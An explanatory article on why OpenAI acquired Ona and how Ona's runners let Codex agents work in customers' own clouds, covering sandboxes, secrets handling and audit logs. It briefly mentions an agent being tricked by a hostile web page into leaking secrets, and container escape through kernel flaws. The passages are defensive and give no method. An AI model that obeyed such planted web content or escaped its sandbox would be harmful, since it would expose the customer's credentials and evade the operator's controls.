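# Why OpenAI wanted Ona's persistent, secure execution environments for Codex agents

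## What did OpenAI buy, and where does a coding agent do its work?

Ona, known until September 2025 as Gitpod, provides cloud machines for software development, first to human developers and later to AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as running a command, and reading the result. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would acquire Ona and bring its technology into Codex. Codex is OpenAI's agent product, which began as a tool for programmers and now also does research, analysis and other work. OpenAI's reason for the acquisition was that agents now work for hours or days and need a place to work that their owners control.

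The purchase depended on regulatory approval and other closing conditions, and Ona told its customers that the two companies would remain separate until the deal closed. The agreement placed Ona's staff with the Codex team. So OpenAI got the software, the people who wrote it and a list of large customers, which Ona said included the oldest bank in the United States and one of Europe's largest pharmaceutical companies.

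Neither side published a price. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI agent orchestration startup Ona* (2026) gives the company's official name as Gitpod GmbH but doesn't report any terms. OpenAI's other recent purchases don't help much in estimating the price, because Quartz put them anywhere from around $60 million, for the health technology company Torch, to more than $6 billion, for Jony Ive's device company io. The figures Ona has released about its size are mostly growth rates, which don't show how big the business is without a starting number. In September 2025 it reported that revenue from enterprise subscriptions had quadrupled in a year and that it had signed one contract worth nearly eight figures. In June 2026 it reported that weekly agent sessions had grown thirteenfold since January.

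### One failing test

Following an agent through a small job makes it easier to see what Ona's software is for. Suppose a shop's invoicing program has a test, a short program that checks its output. The test checks for a total of 107 euros, but the invoicing program returns 100. A developer types a request for the agent to fix the problem.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), explains what Codex does with such a request. A program around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt and sends it to the model. The prompt contains standing instructions, a list of tools the model may request, a note on the current folder and the limits on what commands may do there, and finally the developer's sentence.

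The model produces text and cannot run anything itself. Here, it writes a structured request to run the tests in a particular folder with a time limit. The harness has a machine carry out the request, and the machine prints that the expected result was 107 but the actual result was 100. The harness adds that output to the end of the prompt and calls the model again.

This time the model requests the file that computes totals, which turns out to be missing the line that should add tax. In the third call the model requests an edit, and in the fourth it requests another run of the test, which now passes. The fifth call produces a message telling the developer that the job is done, with no further request, so the loop ends. The repair took five calls to the model and four actions on a machine.

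The work involved three separate components. The model chose each step. The harness carried requests and results back and forth and kept the record of the session. The execution environment, the computer whose files, tools and network access the agent uses, did everything that affected the program. The environment is easy to overlook because the user sees a conversation. But as Bolin points out, a coding agent's main output is often the code it leaves on the machine, and the closing message only signals that the agent has stopped.

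As Bolin described Codex in January 2026, the harness kept the record of the job and sent all of it with every request to the model. One reason was to serve customers who do not let OpenAI store their data. Because the record is resent each time, the total amount of text sent grows with roughly the square of the number of steps, so a job with ten times as many steps sends about a hundred times as much text. OpenAI's servers avoid most of the repeated computation by reusing their work on the part of the prompt that hasn't changed. A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the record grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

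A single request can lead to hundreds of commands. In a job that long, the harness's record of the conversation and the half-finished files on the machine both have to last until the job ends, and saving the conversation does not save the files.

The parts can also be in different places. OpenAI's *Architecture*, a documentation page for developers who build on Codex, lists a remote sandbox, a laptop, a container and a cloud function (a small piece of rented computing) as possible environments. It also allows an agent to have no environment. An agent that only answers questions or calls outside services may not need one, but without it the agent loses the built-in tools for running commands and editing files, so it could not have fixed the invoice.

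The harness can also move. In November 2026 Cloudflare (2026), which rents out computing on its own network, published an experimental adaptation of the Codex loop that runs on its servers and can call an OpenAI model. So you can't tell whose computer runs the commands just from knowing that a company "uses Codex". Most of what Ona built concerns that computer.

### Virtual machines, containers and sandboxes

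Every operating system has a kernel, the core program that divides the processor, memory, disk and network among all the other programs. A virtual machine, or VM, is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Many VMs can run on one physical server, sharing only its hardware.

A container is lighter. It is an isolated set of processes with its own view of the files and the network, and it normally uses the host's kernel. Containers start quickly, and one server can run many of them. But a serious flaw in the shared kernel can let code in any container on that host escape.

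A sandbox is any execution environment that limits how much the code running inside it can affect anything outside. It can be a VM, a container, or an ordinary process on a laptop, if the operating system restricts that process strictly enough. Codex uses restricted processes when it runs on a developer's own computer. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it enforces the restrictions with Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, and with bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux. By default, a command can write only inside the project folder and cannot use the network, and Codex has to ask the developer before going beyond those limits.

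These rules have to cover more than the agent's own edits, because a test is a program and can delete files or send them elsewhere. OpenAI's *Sandbox* therefore applies the same limits to anything a command starts, including test runners.

The layers can nest. A developer can run Codex inside a container on a laptop, and a cloud provider may run a customer's containers inside VMs. Knowing that an agent runs "in a sandbox" tells you very little about how strongly it is isolated.

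### Whose machine?

The simplest place to run the commands is the developer's laptop, which already has the code, tools and logins. With the command-line version of Codex, the harness and the commands both run on the laptop, and only the model runs elsewhere. The drawback, as SiliconANGLE noted in its report on the deal, is that the agents stop when someone turns the workstation off. This hardly matters for the invoice repair, which takes minutes, but it matters a lot for an agent that is to spend the weekend moving a large program to a new version of its programming language. The laptop also holds things unrelated to the project, such as private documents and saved passwords, so the rules around each command have to be strict.

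The agent can instead work on a machine that the AI company runs. Codex offered this from its first release as a cloud agent. OpenAI (2025) described each agent as working in its own cloud container, without internet access, loaded with the user's code and a development environment the user had defined. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI released a new version with reusable environments. VeitB (2026) announced it on the company's developer forum in *Meet the all new Codex Cloud*, promising that agents would keep working after users closed their laptops.

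A closed laptop alone is therefore not a reason to want anything from Ona. The problem with the AI company's machine is that it has to hold the customer's source code and is outside the customer's private network. If the invoice test needs an internal database of tax rates, it will fail there until somebody opens a route to that database, which a bank's security department may well refuse to do.

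The remaining option is a machine in the customer's own cloud. Most large companies rent machines and a private network, often called a virtual private cloud (VPC), under their own account with a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Google Cloud. A machine there stays on when the developer closes their laptop. It can also run on the same network as the databases and internal services the work depends on, and the company's administrators decide what it can access.

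The drawback is that someone has to run the machine. In September 2026, OpenAI opened the Codex harness to outside developers and let them choose between a machine managed by OpenAI, their own infrastructure and a partner's (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). According to OpenAI's documentation, customers who use their own infrastructure are responsible for starting the machine, reconnecting it when the link drops, shutting it down without cutting off work in progress, and saving any files worth keeping. Ona's product does much of this kind of work through a component called a runner, which creates the machines and sets them up.

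Even when the agent works on a machine in the customer's cloud, some data can leave that cloud. In the failing test example, the model had to receive the text of the file to find the missing tax line. If OpenAI runs the model, that text travels to OpenAI in the prompt, wherever the file is stored. The rest of the code, the database, the passwords and the commands themselves stay in the customer's cloud, except for any parts that appear in a command's output. That covers most of what many companies worry about, but it is a narrower promise than "our code never leaves our network", and a buyer could easily mistake one for the other.

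### From Gitpod to Ona

Ona began as Gitpod, which Johannes Landgraf and Christian Weichel founded in 2020, according to 陳 (2026) in *OpenAI收購Ona，打造企業AI代理人雲端執行環境*, a report for the Taiwanese technology outlet iThome. Their first product let a programmer click once on a project stored on GitHub, the code-sharing site, and get a working code editor in the browser. It grew into cloud development environments, which are complete machines in the cloud that already contain a project's code and tools and that a developer can reach from any device. Ona and OpenAI both say that 2 million developers have used them, which 陳 gives as a running total since the start rather than a count of current users.

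A programmer who joins a company often needs days to get its software running on a new laptop. The invoice test might need a particular version of the programming language, thirty libraries, a database with sample data, and a password for the company's internal store of packages. Usually the full list exists only in outdated instructions and colleagues' memories. With Gitpod, a team writes the list into files stored alongside the code. Ona (2025) names two of them, devcontainer.json and automations.yml. Roughly, the first describes the machine and the second describes the jobs to run on it. Gitpod then builds a new machine from these files whenever somebody opens the project.

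An agent is in the position of that new programmer at the start of every task. Nothing is installed, and it has no memory of how the database was set up last time. A new employee can ask a colleague about a strange error, but the model's only information about the machine comes from the prompt and the output of commands. If the database is missing, the invoice test fails for a reason that has nothing to do with tax, and the agent may spend its next twenty calls rewriting correct code. A written recipe for the machine prevents many of these misdiagnoses. It also lets the team delete a machine that an agent has wrecked and build another from the same files.

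Gitpod changed its name to Ona on 2 September 2025, according to the date on Ona's blog. InfoQ's *Gitpod Rebrands to Ona* (2025) described the change as a major shift from work centred on the code editor towards software engineering by AI. Ona now sold its own agents along with the environments. It also offered cautious companies controls such as lists of forbidden commands, a log of every action by a person or an agent, and the option to run the whole system inside their own private networks.

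As evidence of its agents' quality, Ona reported that in the week before the launch they had co-authored 60% of the changes its engineers merged into the main codebase and contributed 72% of the lines. These figures cover only one week at the company selling the product, and it is unclear from "co-authored" how much of the agents' work people had to fix. An anonymous customer's account is more informative, even though Landgraf chose to quote it when announcing the sale. The customer had brought in Ona to give thousands of outside developers cloud machines to work on. Then the developers began handing their work to agents, and the arrangement became "a much bigger thing than we were expecting."

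## Why did OpenAI say Codex needed Ona, and what could Codex already do?

The same customer liked being able to start an agent and walk away, telling Ona, "I keep working while I'm not here." OpenAI based its public case for the purchase on that idea, and added a claim about under what conditions large companies would accept it.

### OpenAI's argument

OpenAI's first point was that Codex's most valuable work had started to take hours or days instead of minutes. Its examples for engineering teams included modernising old applications and fixing security weaknesses, which can involve many files and need a lot of testing.

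Someone who starts a long job doesn't watch it until it ends. They close the laptop, go to a meeting and perhaps check in from a phone. OpenAI therefore wanted the work to continue after the first session and away from the machine where it began, while the person could still check progress, change direction and review the result. This requires an environment that stays on and keeps the agent's files.

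A company takes a bigger risk with an agent that works unattended for two days than with one whose developer watches every command. OpenAI listed what such a company wants to control: where agents run, what they can access, the scope of their credentials, how their activity is logged and how their work is reviewed. It proposed what it calls customer-controlled execution, in which the agent works in the customer's own cloud while OpenAI supplies the model and coordinates the agents and their tasks.

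These steps are less closely connected than they seem. OpenAI's own machines also stay on, so only the desire for control is a reason to use the customer's cloud. A bank would want that control even over a five-minute job that reads payment records.

Ona made its own case in terms of context, control and collaboration. Landgraf argued that large companies seem slow because one wrong change can expose private data or break something customers rely on. Context means that agents work inside the systems the company uses to run its business. For the invoice repair, that would include the internal database of tax rates as well as the invoicing code. Control covers roughly what OpenAI listed. Collaboration means that people and agents can hand a job across teams and sessions without losing its state, and that others can see its progress.

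Landgraf also quoted a customer who could start investigating a security breach from a phone while sitting in a meeting. This example shows the value of context more than that of long running times, because the evidence of a breach is mostly in the company's live systems. An agent with only a copy of the source code wouldn't get far, however long its machine stayed on.

### What five million users tell us

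OpenAI reported that more than 5 million people used Codex each week, up 400% from earlier in the year. Taken literally, that means Codex started from about 1 million weekly users. The monthly growth rate can't be calculated because OpenAI didn't name the starting month.

The figure counts people, so someone who asked Codex one question adds as much to it as an engineer whose agents ran all weekend. It also doesn't separate cloud users from laptop users. Growth that fast could even have made the average job shorter, if new users started with small requests. Ona's thirteenfold rise in weekly agent sessions doesn't show how long agents ran either, since a session can last a minute or a day.

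The announcement includes no figures on how long Codex tasks run, though OpenAI probably has them. The Codex app had a profile page that showed each user their longest task, according to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, its collected documentation as of early June 2026. A chart of task durations across all users would have supported "hours or days" much better than a user count.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

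Outside OpenAI, the best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and reports their 50% time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines this horizon as the time people take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours, though the model itself may take much less or much more time.

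To measure a model's horizon, METR times people attempting a large set of tasks, then has the model attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's usual analysis assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty barely increased for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The hours OpenAI was talking about fall in the range where difficulty rises steadily, so the same proportional gain reflects more improvement there.

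tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, reported that METR's 2025 time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. The horizon is the length of task a model can finish, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR's newest results appeared on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the same account, the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. A forty-hour week is about seventeen times the GPT-5 figure, but the comparison is rough because METR had since changed the test and added far longer and more open-ended tasks.

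The November results also came five months after OpenAI's announcement. At one doubling every 3.6 months, five months is a factor of about 2.6, so a working week in November corresponds to about fifteen hours in June. That is still about two working days, which is easily consistent with OpenAI's claim.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon, such as "a working week". METR's own researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn in the rest of their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the human times behind the horizons. METR averages the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact, even where few people tried a task or nobody finished it. When ErnestScribbler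 allowed for this, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the normal difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a working week could be anything from about two working days to more than two working weeks.

Someone who leaves an agent alone for a weekend wants it to succeed more than half the time. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was only 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its horizon at 50%. If that ratio still held, which is a guess, a model with a one-week horizon at 50% would reach 80% only on tasks of about one working day.

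How well models perform also depends on the kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two tests that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored them and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A likely cause is that developers train models by rewarding success, which works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics.

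This suits OpenAI's engineering examples fairly well. An agent that moves a program to a newer language version can run the tests after every change, so it can notice mistakes without supervision. This is less suited to the long research and analysis that OpenAI also wants Codex to do, where an agent that misjudges a market on Saturday morning may build on the error until Monday.

### How long does the agent itself run?

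None of these figures measures how long the machine has to stay on. An agent might do a week of human work in an hour, in which case an ordinary laptop would be enough. Or it might need five minutes to write a change and six hours to run a slow set of tests. The case for Ona depends on running time, for which there is less public evidence.

OpenAI's documentation describes Codex Security, a product that searches a project for weaknesses an attacker could use. The first scan could take several hours for some projects and multiple days for larger ones. Later scans were usually faster because they concentrated on new changes. The running time depended on the project's size, how long it took to build, and how many suspected weaknesses the agent tested, not on how difficult the work would be for a human.

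OpenAI was already running agent work that lasted for days before it bought Ona. But these scans weaken the argument that Codex needed Ona a little, because Codex Security split the work into separate jobs, ran each one in its own temporary container, saved the results and destroyed the container. A job that lasts for days doesn't always need a machine that runs that long, though it does when each step builds on files, databases or running programs left by earlier steps, as often happens in a large migration.

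A feature called Goal mode comes closer to what OpenAI described in June. A user writes an objective with a clear end point, such as converting all of a project's code from JavaScript to TypeScript, and Codex keeps working until it meets the objective or needs help. For long jobs, the manual told users to pause the goal before losing connectivity and resume it later. Goal mode therefore still depended on the user's connection, which was the problem OpenAI raised in its announcement.

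On balance, the measurements support OpenAI's claim about what models could do by mid-2026, at least for work that a machine can check. Only OpenAI knows whether many Codex users were giving it jobs that ran for hours.

### Codex already had a cloud

OpenAI wrote that Ona would expand Codex "beyond work tied to a single device or active session". But OpenAI still offered the Codex cloud agents of 2025, and by the spring of 2026 the service around them had grown quite elaborate. OpenAI never mentioned Codex cloud, so a reader could easily conclude that Codex had no cloud service until then.

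OpenAI's *Codex web*, a documentation page from May 2026, describes agents that work in the background and in parallel, each in a cloud environment. Developers could start them from a browser or their code editor, or by tagging Codex in a GitHub discussion. The manual also lists the iPhone app and the workplace chat service Slack as ways to start them. A developer could therefore hand over the invoice repair from a phone, switch the phone off and find the finished change later.

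Before any of that, the company had to connect its GitHub account and choose which repositories Codex could use. A repository contains a project's code and the history of its changes. Every task's container started from the same standard image, a ready-made set of files called universal. *Codex Cloud Environments*, an independent guide from the end of May 2026, lists its contents as Ubuntu Linux with Python, Node.js, Rust, Go and several other languages. The image was public, so a team could test its setup on its own computers first.

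Codex could then automatically run common package managers, the programs that fetch the libraries a project uses. If the project needed anything unusual, the team wrote a setup script. In the invoice example, the script might install a database and fill it with sample orders.

Setup can take minutes, so Codex kept a copy of the prepared container for up to 12 hours. For a new task within that time, Codex started from the copy, switched to the right version of the code and could run a short maintenance script to update the libraries. If somebody changed the setup script or the secrets, Codex discarded the copy and prepared a new container. On business plans, everyone with access to the environment shared the same copy.

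As OpenAI described it, Codex cached the container as the setup script left it, before the agent had done anything, so the cache did not preserve the agent's work as persistent state. That work came back as a diff, a list of the lines the agent had changed, which the developer could turn into a pull request, GitHub's term for a proposed change that others can review. A diff is enough for the invoice repair, but it might leave out most of the work of a migration that has spent two days converting a test database.

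Codex did not give the agent access to secrets. Suppose the invoice program needs a password to download the company's private libraries. The setup script could use the password, but Codex removed it before the agent started, so the agent could not leak it by accident or because a hostile web page had tricked it. OpenAI's *Codex*, an export of the documentation from March 2026, already describes this arrangement. The drawback was that the agent couldn't use the password later, when it might need to log in to something. A team could instead store the password as an ordinary environment variable, a setting that programs on the machine can read. The password would then last for the whole task, but the agent could leak it.

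Internet access was split the same way, with the setup script able to go online and the agent blocked by default. A team could give the agent access to all sites or only chosen ones, and could limit it to the types of web request that normally fetch information without sending any. None of these settings let the agent reach a database on the company's private network.

Codex handled parallel work more easily. Developers could use the command line to request up to four attempts at a task and keep the best one. Business customers also got larger machines for their cloud tasks.

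Codex cloud had two limits that would have bothered Ona's customers. First, it worked only with repositories on GitHub's own hosted service. OpenAI directed customers that kept their code on internal servers, such as banks, to a software kit for building something similar on their own infrastructure. Second, people had to create each environment by hand on a settings page, which was manageable for a few projects but tedious for hundreds. As of May 2026, according to *Codex Cloud Environments*, there was no command to create, list or change an environment.

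### Running Codex on the company's own machines

A company that didn't want its code in OpenAI's containers had other options, and they came closer to Ona's product than the announcement suggests.

The simplest option was to leave a computer on. By June 2026, a user could start tasks, approve commands and read results from a phone while the Codex app ran on a Mac or Windows computer. Remote access stopped if the computer slept or lost its connection, or if Codex was closed. OpenAI said a Mac laptop with its lid closed stayed available only if an external display was connected. Scheduled tasks on local projects also ran only if the computer was on and Codex was open.

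The Codex app could also open a project on another computer over SSH, the standard encrypted way to log in remotely. Every command then ran on that computer, and every file stayed there. OpenAI recommended this for projects that already lived in a remote development environment. A company could therefore have an agent working inside its own network without OpenAI acquiring Ona, by renting a virtual machine in its own cloud, next to its tax-rate database, and installing Codex on it.

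But the company then had to run the machine itself. Developers who shared one machine could disrupt each other's work, and a company that wanted a clean machine for every task had to write its own software to provide one. A phone could still connect to the machine only through a Codex app running on another computer.

Codex also let administrators give different groups different permissions and forbid risky settings on laptops with rules that users couldn't override. If Codex couldn't download the rules that OpenAI delivered from its servers and had no valid saved copy, it ran without them. To access code, Codex used short-lived GitHub tokens with the fewest permissions each operation required, and it respected the limits that the customer had already set on GitHub.

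Companies could export a log of prompts and responses that showed who ran each task and when. OpenAI kept these records for up to 30 days and excluded use through an API key, the kind of login that automated programs often use. The March documentation also describes a feed, off by default, that sends events such as approvals and command results to a company's own logging system. Codex could also check pull requests before a person looked at them, and OpenAI reported using Codex this way for all of its own pull requests.

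Codex mainly lacked a managed service that could create machines in the customer's cloud, connect them safely to private systems and preserve them between sessions. The table shows this as of early June 2026. In September, OpenAI began letting developers attach environments they host themselves.

| What OpenAI said was needed | What Codex already offered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Work that lasts for hours or days | Background tasks in OpenAI's cloud; Goal mode; security scans that could run for days | A documented way to keep an agent's whole machine, beyond a 12-hour copy of its setup |
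| Freedom from one device or session | Cloud tasks that continued without the laptop; control of a computer from a phone | The same freedom for local work, which stopped if the computer slept |
| Control over where agents run | OpenAI's containers, the user's own computer, or any machine reachable by SSH | A managed service that creates and removes machines in the customer's cloud |
| Control over what agents can access | A choice of GitHub repositories; internet access off by default, with lists of permitted sites | Support in Codex cloud for code kept outside GitHub's hosted service; a ready-made route to private databases |
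| Limited credentials | Short-lived GitHub tokens; secrets that Codex removed before the agent started | A protected way for a cloud agent to use a secret while it worked |
| Logs of activity | Exportable records, kept for up to 30 days; an optional feed to the company's own system | Coverage of API-key use in the standard export; longer storage by OpenAI |
| Review of finished work | Diffs, pull requests and automatic code review | Little for code on GitHub; the same cloud workflow for code kept elsewhere |

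## How does Ona run an agent inside a customer's own cloud?

Ona provides the managed service that Codex lacked in June 2026. The product has two parts. Ona hosts the first, the management plane, which handles sign-in, settings, policies and coordination. The second, the runner, does everything that involves the customer's code, and the customer can install it in its own cloud.

This division stayed the same after OpenAI bought Ona, a purchase that Ona says was completed on 10 August 2026. But between late October and the end of November, Ona rewrote parts of its documentation on where agents can run and which customers can start them.

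### What each part holds

In Ona's *Architecture Overview*, as of July 2026, the management plane handles user identities, organisation settings, policies and the dashboard. The runner creates environments, fetches source code, delivers passwords and other secrets, and runs the agents, builds and tests. It also stores the credentials for the service that hosts the customer's code.

Ona calls the split "a security boundary" because, it claims, source code, credentials and build artefacts (the programs and packages a build produces) never reach the management plane. If so, an attacker who broke into Ona's hosted systems might find a bank's policies and list of users, but no copy of its payments software.

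That list leaves out an agent's conversation with its user, which often contains a lot of code. Ona (2026) reported in its April release notes for the AWS runner that agent conversations are stored in a database in the customer's own AWS account and backed up to Amazon's file storage there.

The runner sends some information to Ona. According to Ona's *Networking*, an AWS runner checks every five minutes whether it can reach the Amazon services it depends on, and reports the result to the management plane. Ona can also collect operating figures, such as counts of requests to the AI model by outcome. Ona says these figures contain no prompts, responses or credentials.

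Ona gives two more reasons for the split. A company can set its rules once, on the management plane, and have every runner enforce them. It can also put runners in several regions, or with several cloud providers, and still manage them from one dashboard.

The boundary limits where data goes, which protects the bank well against a leak from Ona's servers but much less against bad software from Ona. The customer still has to trust Ona, because the runner is Ona's software, takes instructions from the management plane, and updates itself. On Google Cloud, the runner's account can manage virtual machines, networking and secrets, so a faulty or malicious update would run inside the customer's boundary with those permissions.

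### A library upgrade at a bank

Suppose a bank's payments service reads payment messages with a library that has a known security flaw. The fixed version renames some functions, so the bank's code has to change too. The bank uses AWS and has one runner in Frankfurt and another in Ohio.

A developer signs in to Ona's dashboard and opens the payments project, which is a repository with its shared settings, access rules and secrets. They pick a branch and an environment class, which sets the machine's processor, memory and storage. Each runner has its own classes, so choosing a Frankfurt class also chooses the Frankfurt runner. So far, everything has run in the management plane, on Ona's machines. A schedule could also start the job without the developer. For instance, one of Ona's examples is an agent that scans for known security flaws and submits the updates.

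The Frankfurt runner is a small group of containers that Amazon's Fargate service keeps running in a private network in the bank's account. It uses EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, to start a new VM in that network. If the chosen group of data centres has no suitable machines left, the runner tries another group. Before Ona added this fallback in May 2026, the launch failed in such cases.

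Next, the runner uses its stored credentials to clone the repository, which means copying the payments code and its history onto the VM. The VM still needs the right version of Java, the test database and the other things the tests depend on, which come from the Dev Container file.

### The Dev Container file

This file is devcontainer.json, one of the two setup files that Gitpod's customers already stored alongside their code. It follows a published specification, Development Containers. The specification's *Dev Container metadata reference* explains that any tool that supports the specification can use the file, so a bank that writes one for Ona can also use it with those other tools.

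The file usually names an image to start from, and Microsoft publishes images for Java, Python and several other languages. The team can add packaged installers called features, such as one for GitHub's command-line tool. It can also list extra containers to start alongside the main one. One sample in Ona's *Container configuration* starts an application next to a PostgreSQL database, which is close to what the payments tests need.

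The runner follows this file to set up containers inside the bank's new VM. The VM separates this task from all others, and the containers supply the tools. The runner then starts the jobs in the second file, such as filling the database with invented payments. The agent gets the same setup as a human developer on the project.

When these files define several containers, Ona requires a particular network setting on each. Omitting it can lock people out of the environment, and they then have to delete the environment. If the main container fails to build or start, Ona starts a temporary one with the code attached so someone can read the logs, correct the file and rebuild. Ona lists this need for manual repair as a known limitation. A scheduled upgrade that hit such an error overnight would probably wait for an engineer.

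Ona therefore recommends running the project's own commands in the environment before handing it to an agent. The bank would first check that the payments tests pass with the old library. If they fail later, the upgrade is the likely cause.

Even a perfect Dev Container differs from the live payments system. Development Containers describes such containers as being for work before release, and they may include tools that a team would leave out of the released version. Passing tests are good evidence that the upgrade works, but the bank would still want its usual checks before release.

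### From the first command to the pull request

Once the environment is ready, the developer opens the conversation menu, chooses Codex and describes the upgrade. The Codex harness starts on the VM in the bank's account, while the model runs elsewhere. The harness can read AGENTS.md, a file where the payments team has written down its conventions.

The agent changes the library's version number and runs the tests on the VM. If three tests fail because the code still uses the old function names, the agent replaces those names and runs the tests again. When a schedule started the job, nobody may be there to answer the agent's questions. Agents running scheduled jobs used to get stuck waiting for a reply, so in April 2026 Ona made the system reject their questions immediately and leave them to carry on alone. That keeps the upgrade moving, but the agent may guess at something a developer would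 have wanted to decide.

When the tests pass, the agent opens a pull request on the service that hosts the bank's code, and a colleague reviews it like any other change. The VM can then stop, and its disk keeps the files so the developer can resume. According to Ona's *Development environments*, Ona archives the environment after a period without activity and can delete it automatically.

The management plane mainly took the request and coordinated the runner. Cloning, setup, edits and tests all ran on machines in the bank's cloud account.

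### Ona Cloud, AWS and Google Cloud

Ona offered Ona Cloud for smaller companies that might not want to operate a runner. Ona ran both the runner and the management plane. New customers automatically got a runner in Frankfurt or Northern Virginia when they signed up. Their code was then on Ona's infrastructure, though Ona kept it separate from the management plane.

Ona's *Runner infrastructure* still listed Ona Cloud as an option on 22 October 2026. By 25 November, Ona listed only AWS and Google Cloud as places to put a runner. It looks as though Ona was withdrawing Ona Cloud, at least for new customers, even though that option had made its product easy to try.

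The table compares the three, using the October documentation for Ona Cloud.

| | Ona Cloud | AWS runner | Google Cloud runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where agents work | VMs on Ona's infrastructure | EC2 VMs in the customer's account | Compute Engine VMs in the customer's project |
| What the runner uses | Services that Ona manages | Containers on Fargate; MemoryDB and S3 for conversations | A container on Compute Engine; Redis for its state; Cloud Storage for cached builds |
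| Installation | None | A CloudFormation template | A Terraform module |
| Setup time, according to Ona | Instant | 30–60 minutes | 30–60 minutes |
| Private networking | Standard settings only | PrivateLink, VPN, internal load balancer | Internal load balancer, private access to Google's services |
| Location of code | Ona's infrastructure | The customer's private network, in one region per runner | The customer's private network, in the region the customer chooses |
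| Maintenance | Ona | Ona updates the runner software; the customer upgrades the infrastructure | Ona updates the runner software; the customer upgrades the infrastructure |

CloudFormation and Terraform both build cloud infrastructure from a written description. On AWS, an administrator creates the runner in Ona's dashboard, which produces a link to a template with the runner's identity already filled in. AWS then builds the infrastructure in 20 to 25 minutes, according to Ona. The equivalent step on GCP takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to Ona's *Setup GCP runner*.

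These times leave out most of the preparation. Before installing on AWS, the customer needs permission to create the infrastructure, a private network that spans two or three groups of data centres, a domain name it controls and a security certificate for that domain. After the installation, changes to the domain's settings can take up to another hour to spread. At a bank, different teams may own the network, the domain and the permissions, and getting them to agree could easily take longer than the installation.

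Private networking also takes some setup. AWS customers can use PrivateLink to connect their network to outside services without going over the public internet. A runner with no internet access needs the eighteen private connections to Amazon's services that Ona lists, plus one to the management plane. Ona's PrivateLink address for the management plane is in Northern Virginia, so the Frankfurt runner can keep the bank's code in Germany while its coordination traffic crosses the Atlantic. A European regulator might well ask about that traffic.

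Developers connect through a load balancer, which directs each connection to the right environment. The load balancer can be internal, accepting connections only from the private network and networks linked to it, or external, reachable from the public internet. On Google Cloud the external kind is the default, so a bank that wants a fully private installation has to choose the internal kind and create extra subnets for it.

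A runner stays in the AWS region where the customer installed it. To serve developers elsewhere, the customer installs another runner. Ona supports fifteen AWS regions. On Google Cloud, customers can also encrypt stored data with keys they manage.

### Who keeps it up to date?

Ona still handles some of the upkeep when the runner is installed in the customer's own account. It publishes new versions of the runner's software, and the AWS runner installs ordinary updates automatically. The customer can set a maintenance window for these updates.

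Customers have to apply changes to the underlying AWS infrastructure themselves. An upgrade in April 2026 made environments unreachable for 10 to 15 minutes. Another, in September, changed the runner's permissions in AWS, and a customer who updated only the runner's software would have kept the old permissions.

In May 2026 Ona moved the machines that agents work on to a new version of Ubuntu Linux, which cut known security flaws from 6,731 to 275. But such fixes generally apply only to new machines. In its 20 November release notes, Ona told customers to create new environments after updating the runner, because Ona doesn't patch existing VMs in place.

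This conflicts a little with the reason OpenAI gave for the purchase. If an agent stays on one machine throughout a long migration, the security flaws the machine started with stay too. That doesn't matter for the library upgrade, which takes an afternoon, but for work that lasts weeks, the bank has to choose between moving the agent to a new machine and leaving known flaws in the old one.

### How Codex came to run on Ona

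When OpenAI announced the purchase, Ona's agent, Ona Agent, used models from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. In August 2026, before the deal closed, Anthropic told Ona that it would soon end Ona's access to those models. According to Ona, Anthropic linked the decision to the planned sale.

Ona immediately withdrew the agent from Ona Cloud for customers who relied on Ona's access to Anthropic's models and moved their automated jobs to the closest OpenAI model. Enterprise customers with their own Anthropic keys could keep using the agent, but Ona strongly recommended that they switch to Codex.

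This reversed Ona's earlier position. Its marketing article *The enterprise version of Codex just dropped (but it's not from OpenAI)* (2025) presented Ona as the alternative to Codex for large organisations and warned them against depending on one provider's models. In August 2026, Ona still promised that customers could run other companies' agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, in its environments.

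The replacement, Codex Agent, is the open-source Codex harness running inside an Ona environment. For the bank, the harness runs on the same VM as the payments code and tests. The harness still needs a model, and under Ona's instructions for AWS and Google Cloud runners, the customer must arrange access to one.

An administrator selects the runner in Ona's settings, then enters a key and the web address of OpenAI's model service or a compatible one. As of 22 November 2026, Ona also supported Amazon Bedrock, which lets AWS customers call models from their AWS account. With any of these services, the model receives the code that the agent reads, so Ona's *GCP runners* overstates the protection when it says that source code never leaves the customer's infrastructure.

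Because the connection belongs to the runner, the bank can send all model requests from Frankfurt through its own gateway, a server that checks and records them. The bank can also tag each request with the employee number of whoever created the environment. But if the system can't work out the number, Ona says, the request goes ahead without it and the conversation shows a warning. A bank that depends on those numbers would have to set its gateway to refuse requests that lack one.

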